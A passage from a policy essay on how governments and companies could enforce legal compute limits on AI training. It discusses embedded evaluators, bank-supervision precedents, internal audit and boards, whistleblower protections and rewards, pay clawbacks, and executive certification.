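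There are good reasons to restrict what evaluators publish. Someone with employee-like access will learn training methods that competitors would pay a great deal for, and may later work for one of them. A narrow reporting duty would avoid most of the problem. Evaluators could keep technical details confidential but would have to tell the regulator, without asking the company's permission, whether each run had stayed within its approved compute.

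### What happened when supervisors worked inside banks

Amodei cites banking as a precedent because some bank supervisors work alongside the employees they oversee, but the precedent is mixed. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described supervisors who deferred to the banks, hesitated to speak up and weakened their findings to reach consensus.

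If Carmen Segarra's account is right, the problem persisted in 2012. Segarra was a New York Fed examiner working inside Goldman Sachs. She was dismissed after seven months and said it was because she refused to soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied this, and the courts threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds. But in a meeting she secretly recorded, a senior supervisor called a Goldman transaction "legal but shady", and the team did little to challenge the transaction.

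Rotating supervisors makes them less likely to become too friendly with the bank they oversee, but it also means they know less about it. In 2012 a trading unit at JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion. The Federal Reserve's inspector general later found that the New York Fed had planned to examine the unit but never did, and that its supervisory team had lost significant knowledge about the bank because of a reorganisation in 2011.

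Supervisors can also find a problem and fail to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

Flawed supervision may still be useful. Kandrac and Schlusche studied the effects of reduced supervision in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021). In 1983, the regulator of American savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans, moved one of its district offices from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of the supervisory staff didn't move with it, and examinations in the district became less frequent. The rules stayed the same, so the episode comes close to isolating the effect of supervision.

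The associations in that district took more risks than those elsewhere, and their failures cost more. The comparison is imperfect because the district included Texas, where oil and property markets were unusually volatile. Deposit insurance also meant that the owners were risking mostly other people's money, but AI companies are in a similar position if most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on others. The study concerns the amount of supervision and doesn't show that embedded supervisors do better than visiting ones.

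Embedded evaluators at an AI company might be easier to win over than bank examiners, because they have no legal power to order the company to stop and it could offer them jobs at several times their salary. American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving their post before working for a bank they oversaw, and a similar rule for evaluators would cost little. A second, off-site team could also review the evaluators' reports, which would preserve the resident team's knowledge while leaving the final judgment to people less friendly with the company.

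### Internal audit and the board

Companies can also employ an internal audit team to check on management. Schuett (2023) uses the term for a team that is independent of senior management, continually assesses how the company manages risk and reports to the board of directors. For a training run, the team would compare the forecast, the approval, the compute record and the bills, and investigate any differences. Testing the finished model wouldn't be enough, because a model's abilities don't reveal how much compute was used to train it. The team will understand the company's systems better than outsiders do, but its members' careers depend on the company, which is one reason to have outside auditors do some of the work.

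Internal audit has sometimes stopped very senior people. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper's audit team at WorldCom, an American telecoms company, found that the company had disguised $3.8 billion of ordinary expenses as investments. The finance chief, who was behind the scheme, asked Cooper to postpone the audit. She went to the head of the board's audit committee instead, and within weeks the board had dismissed the finance chief and made the fraud public. The chief executive had already resigned, which probably helped.

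These controls then depend on the board. Fan and Nguyen, in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, discuss a mandatory board committee on security and safety for AI start-ups, and the accord's fourth layer is similar. Directors who own a lot of shares will feel pressure from investors, and even independent directors usually know only what managers tell them. Anthropic and OpenAI have each tried to reduce investors' influence on their boards.

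Anthropic gave the power to elect some of its directors to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. As Anthropic described the arrangement in 2023, the trust would eventually choose a majority of the board, but a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. The trust can request outside reviews, so it doesn't have to rely only on managers for information. But it doesn't approve training runs. To stop one, it would have to learn about the run and then persuade or replace directors, which could take longer than the run itself.

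Under OpenAI's reorganisation of October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The foundation's safety and security committee can halt the release of a model. In agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI accepted that directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. But most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and the foundation held about a quarter of the company's shares, so its charitable work depends on OpenAI's commercial success. The power to halt a release would also do little about a breach that took place entirely in training or internal deployment.

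A board can dismiss a chief executive who orders a breach, but employees can get a dismissal reversed by threatening to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

### A rogue team and a rogue chief executive

| Control | Against a research team acting alone | If the chief executive wants the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Approval inside the company | Strong, if nobody can get chips without it | Weak |
| Approval by an outside agency | Strong | Fairly strong, because the company must defy the agency or lie to it |
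| Automatic stop at the approved compute | Strong | Weak |
| Compute record checked by the company | Strong | Weak |
| Compute record checked against suppliers' own figures | Strong | Strong, if suppliers report directly to the regulator |
| Restricted access to new models | Fairly strong | Weak |
| Embedded evaluators | Strong | Strong only if they can report outside the company |
| Internal audit and an independent board | Fairly strong | Depends on whether directors find out in time and act |

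These ratings are judgements, since nobody has tested the controls against a real limit. A research team acting alone would struggle to carry out a large forbidden run in any well-managed company, because it can't get 30,000 chips for three months without other departments noticing. It could more easily let reinforcement learning run over its budget or use a new model a few days early. Ordinary internal controls suit those breaches well and cost little compared with the run.

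A chief executive can overrule the approver, have the automatic stop lifted and tell the administrators to grant access. Controls still work in that case only if they send information out of the company, or require permission from outside it, regardless of what the chief executive wants. A regulator that received reports of chip-hours from cloud providers and electricity use from power companies would be harder to deceive than the Japanese ministry that relied on Toshiba Machine's own statements. These suppliers would need a legal duty to report, since they earn more when their customers train more.

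Internal controls make it harder for a chief executive to act alone. If a breach needs six people to cooperate and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47 per cent. In practice it would be lower, because the chief executive could choose people who were likely to agree. A refusal also achieves little if the company can quietly replace the person who refused, unless that person tells someone outside the company.

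## Whistleblowing, pay and personal liability

A manager can gain from ordering a breach that harms the company, because the manager collects a bonus within months and the company pays most of the penalty years later. Staff who know about the breach could lose their jobs and shares by reporting it, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Governments can change the incentives for both managers and staff.

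### When a breach pays the manager

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a secret one-month lead is worth $17 billion to a company, and that the company has a one-in-three chance of being caught and fined $60 billion. On average the breach costs the company $3 billion, so its owners wouldn't want it. But the head of research gets a $20 million bonus if the next model beats a rival's by the end of the year. If the breach is discovered, the company will fire the head of research, who will lose $30 million in unvested shares, which employees receive only after staying for a set time. The head of research therefore expects to gain $20 million and lose $10 million.

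The manager's shares barely change this. A loss of $3 billion is 0.2 per cent of the value of a $1.5 trillion company, so the manager's $30 million in shares would lose about $60,000. A founder who owned 2 per cent of the company would lose about $60 million and would probably oppose the breach, but would want it too if the fine were smaller.

| What the manager loses if caught | Expected result for the manager | Chance of discovery needed to deter |
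|---|---|---|
| $30m in unvested shares | +$10m | 67% |
| The shares and the $20m bonus | +$3m | 40% |
| The shares, the bonus and $30m of deferred pay from earlier years | −$7m | 25% |

Taking back the bonus isn't enough to deter a manager who would probably get away with a breach. The manager has to risk much more than that. Better detection would also deter breaches, and the manager's own staff are best placed to provide it.

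### What staff would know

Large training runs involve many people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts the contributors that companies listed for three models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The companies define a contributor differently, and the lists probably leave out many data-centre, supplier and product staff.

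Far fewer people would know that a run was illegal. In a data centre that inspectors already know about, the people most likely to know are the researchers working on the run, the managers who ordered it, the staff who oversee the computing cluster, and anyone who altered a lawful project to hide it. If the data centre were secret, they would also include its builders, its chip and power suppliers, and staff in finance and procurement.

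Suppose 20 people know enough to recognise the breach. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18 per cent. If protection and rewards raise each person's chance to 5 per cent, the chance of at least one report rises to 64 per cent.

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could show employees what the company has declared about their own work, so that more of them would notice a false declaration. An engineer who spent three months on a run would see that the company had reported six weeks, even without knowing the total compute. They also suggest that inspectors regularly meet all the relevant staff, for the same length of time each, in a building the inspectors control, so that the company can't tell who reported something. Both sides would agree in advance on what employees may disclose, to protect training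 methods.

Baker and colleagues designed these meetings for countries that might try to block or alter a whistleblower's messages. A breach that the employee's own government has not approved is easier to report, because the government wants to know about it, and a confidential line to the regulator might be enough. Baker and colleagues still say it is unclear how well whistleblowing would work, since a company might involve only a few loyal people. Automation could reduce the number further. They raise the possibility of requiring companies to train AI systems that do engineering work to report violations, and note that disabling this behaviour would require people who could report it.

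### Exit agreements and dismissals

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later described the Bing tests in India, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After press coverage in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares and released most former employees from the promise.

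In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the dangers they feared weren't illegal. A binding limit would largely solve the second problem, because an employee who reported a training run above a legal cap would be reporting a crime or at least a violation.

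The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in October 2026 shows how uncertain staff's position still is. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Tomek Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), Mikita Balesni says OpenAI told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". OpenAI said that all three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

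Outsiders can't tell who is right, and Koch runs an organisation that helps AI whistleblowers. But the researchers feared that the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely, which could happen whatever OpenAI's reasons were. Embedded evaluators depend on employees being willing to talk to them.

### Protection in California, Washington and Europe

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law's transparency rules. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident, of a kind the law specifies, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate.

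The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Each month they must update the person who made a report, and each quarter they must share the reports with officers and directors, leaving out anyone a report accuses. Companies usually give another reason for dismissing an employee who made a report. If the employee shows that reporting contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

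These special protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) still describes the law as a step forward, partly because it protects internal reports and requires companies to tell staff their rights.

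LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California's general labour law already protects any employee who reports a violation of law to the government. If a compute cap became law, an ordinary pretraining engineer would therefore be protected for reporting a breach of it. A contractor probably would not be, and neither would an outside evaluator. The law also does not list private evaluators such as METR among the people staff may safely tell. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, about what Anthropic took in every five seconds in the third quarter, but an employee can also sue for damages.

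Ziosi (2026) says in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. But Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft federal bill that would displace state AI laws, possibly including SB 53's protections.

A separate federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), went to a Senate committee in May 2025. It had not become law by August 2026, and if Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The bill would cover contractors and former employees as well as current staff, and would protect reports to Congress. Someone who lost a job for reporting could get it back with double the lost pay, and confidentiality agreements could not take these rights away.

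Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but note that it doesn't clearly protect unvested shares, staff of outside evaluation organisations, or employees who refuse an order to break the law. It also requires an employee who reports a danger to show that the company failed to respond appropriately, so the company could cite almost any response as a defence. Gitau and colleagues propose fines for retaliation of up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue, or about $500 million for Anthropic.

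The European Union's protection is broader. Since August 2026, its 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered violations of the AI Act. It protects contractors, former staff and relatives who could suffer retaliation, and it allows people to go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. The Commission's AI Office has had an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. It is less clear how much the directive would help an engineer employed in San Francisco, where much of the evidence of a breach would be.

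### Do rewards work?

None of these laws pays people for reporting, though other American programmes do. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. Baker and colleagues put its awards for 2023 at $600 million, nearly half of which went to one person.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) covers 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed about 17 per cent of them, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent. In health care, where an employee who exposes fraud against the government can claim part of the money recovered, employees revealed 41 per cent of the cases. In industries without such rewards, they revealed 14 per cent. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not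 explain the whole gap. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, pushed out or given a substantially different job for speaking up.

Better evidence comes from *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), in which Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos studied lawsuits under the False Claims Act, the law behind the health-care rewards. American appeals courts disagree on how to interpret the Act, so rewards are easier to win in some regions than in others. Where rulings favoured whistleblowers, employees filed more lawsuits, the government investigated them for longer, and a larger share ended in settlements. This suggests that the money did not mainly attract weak claims, which would have lowered the share of settlements.

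Rewards may also prevent misconduct. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Berger and Lee estimate that the SEC's programme reduced accounting fraud by 12 to 22 per cent at the companies it affected most. British regulators decided against a similar programme in 2014, saying they saw no evidence that it would bring more or better reports. The later studies weaken that argument, but they concern fraud, which leaves accounts that a court can examine, while a report about a training run might depend on technical judgements that are harder to confirm.

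Baker and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers only when someone can independently confirm the allegation. A reward for reporting a breach of a compute limit should probably also shrink if the employee waits. Otherwise an engineer could earn more by letting a small breach grow into a large one.

### Employees with millions in shares

Many of the people who would know about a breach may stay quiet because they own shares worth millions and would lose money by exposing it. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal found some support for this in *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016). Companies that misreported their accounts gave ordinary staff more stock options while doing so, and those that gave more were less likely to face a whistleblower's allegation.

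An AI engineer with $5 million in unvested shares would lose $500,000 if the share price fell by 10 per cent, but the whole $5 million if dismissed. Most of the pressure to stay silent therefore comes from the fear of losing the job. A law that made the company replace unvested shares after retaliation would remove much of that pressure, so the gap that Gitau and colleagues found in the federal bill is important.

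A reward could cover the rest. If the engineer expected to lose all $5 million and saw a 20 per cent chance that the report would lead to a payment, the reward would have to exceed $25 million, which is less than 0.1 per cent of a $34 billion fine. The SEC's minimum reward of 10 per cent would come to $3.4 billion, so a lawmaker could set a much lower percentage.

Employees also respond differently to financial incentives. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million without any prospect of a reward, and a regulator needs only one informed person to come forward. But an employee who believes that the company must beat a more reckless rival may stay silent whatever the financial incentive to report.

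### Deferring pay and taking it back

A company can hold back part of a manager's pay for several years and cancel it if a breach comes to light. It can also demand back money it has already paid, though that is harder once the manager has spent it or moved abroad. The deferral has to be long because the four deliberate breaches in the arms, export and emissions cases took between two and seven years to become public. A three-year deferral would have ended too early for several of them.

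Since 2023, a US SEC rule has required any listed company that has to correct its accounts to take back bonuses its executives wouldn't have received on the correct figures, even if the executives did nothing wrong. The rule now applies to Anthropic, but a forbidden training run wouldn't trigger it unless the accounts were also wrong. A government could write a similar rule for breaches of an AI limit. It would have to check that companies obeyed the rule, since ZTE paid bonuses it had promised to withhold.

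Studies suggest that recovery clauses reduce the behaviour they cover. Chan, Chen and colleagues reported in 2012 that American companies that adopted them voluntarily later corrected their accounts less often. In 2015 they found that managers at such companies relied more on other ways of improving results that the clauses did not penalise, such as cutting research spending. If an AI company recovered bonuses only for runs above the cap, its managers might likewise count one run as two to stay under it. Companies that choose such clauses may also already be more careful than others, which would make the clauses look more effective than they are.

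Deferring pay for longer isn't always better. In a theoretical paper, *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2022), Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp find that moderate deferral reliably makes bank managers more careful only if they have good offers elsewhere, because the bank then has to keep the whole package attractive. In their model, very long deferral leads the bank to change the rest of the contract in ways that weaken the manager's incentive to control risk. Leading AI researchers have good offers elsewhere, which favours moderate deferral. But a rival can remove the effect of deferral by compensating the manager for everything forfeited by leaving.

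### Making named executives answerable

A manager who can't be tied to a decision has little to fear from any of these measures. One remedy is to have a named executive sign a statement that the company has complied. Since 2002 the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed American companies have had to certify their accounts, and an executive who wilfully signs a false certificate can go to prison for up to 20 years. An AI law could require the head of research and the chief executive to certify every quarter that no run had exceeded its approved compute.

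Prosecutors still have to prove that the person knew the statement was false. In 2005, in the first major trial under the 2002 law, a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, chief executive of the health-care company HealthSouth, although five of its former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. Certification would work better with the written forecasts, approvals and compute records described earlier, because they would show what an executive had seen before signing.

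British regulators can punish senior bank managers for a bank's breach without proving that they knew about it. Under a regime in force since 2016, every bank must give the regulators a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can fine or ban that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped this requirement before the regime began.

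The best-known penalty went to Jes Staley, who as chief executive of Barclays tried in 2016 to identify a whistleblower who had criticised a new recruit in an anonymous letter. Regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018 and Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000, but he kept his job. Regulators have fined few other senior managers under the regime. In a 2020 review by the Bank of England's supervisory arm, about 95 per cent of firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. Firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator that, and the survey did not measure how often they broke rules.

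Stronger evidence comes from nineteenth-century New England, where bank managers could lose personal wealth if their bank failed. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran describe in *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021) how new marriage laws shielded wives' property from their husbands' creditors, but only for couples who married after the laws took effect. Banks whose managers had this protection borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. The managers did not choose when the laws changed, so this is a better test than comparing companies that chose different pay contracts. It suggests that the risk of personal loss makes managers more likely to obey rules, at least where the managers are part owners of small banks.

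Personal liability also has drawbacks. Executives may demand higher pay for the risk, or avoid asking questions whose answers they would have to certify. Careful people may turn the job down and leave it to someone more reckless. A standard of reasonable steps partly addresses these drawbacks, because it protects managers who looked for problems and penalises those who avoided learning about them.

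### What companies can do without a law

| Measure | What a company can do alone | What needs law |
|---|---|---|
| Exit agreements | Stop restricting reports about safety or breaches | Make such restrictions void everywhere |
| Reporting channels | Give staff an anonymous line to the board and let them speak freely to evaluators | Protect contractors and evaluators, and punish retaliation |
| Rewards | Pay for reports made inside the company | Pay whistleblowers out of fines |
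| Deferred and recoverable pay | Write it into managers' contracts | Set minimum terms for every competitor |
| Certification | Require executives to sign off on each run | Make a false signature an offence |
| Personal liability | Dismiss those responsible | Impose fines that no employer or insurer may pay, bans and prison |

A company's own measures mostly constrain people below the chief executive, and the chief executive can usually change them. These measures can also put the company at a disadvantage in hiring. If one company deferred half of its researchers' pay for five years while its rivals paid in full immediately, some of its best researchers would leave.

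Governments compete in the same way. Britain used to make its most senior bankers wait up to seven years for part of their bonuses. In October 2025 its regulators cut the wait to four years, partly to help London attract bankers. Countries that agree on an AI limit could avoid this competition by agreeing on rules for managers' pay at the same time.
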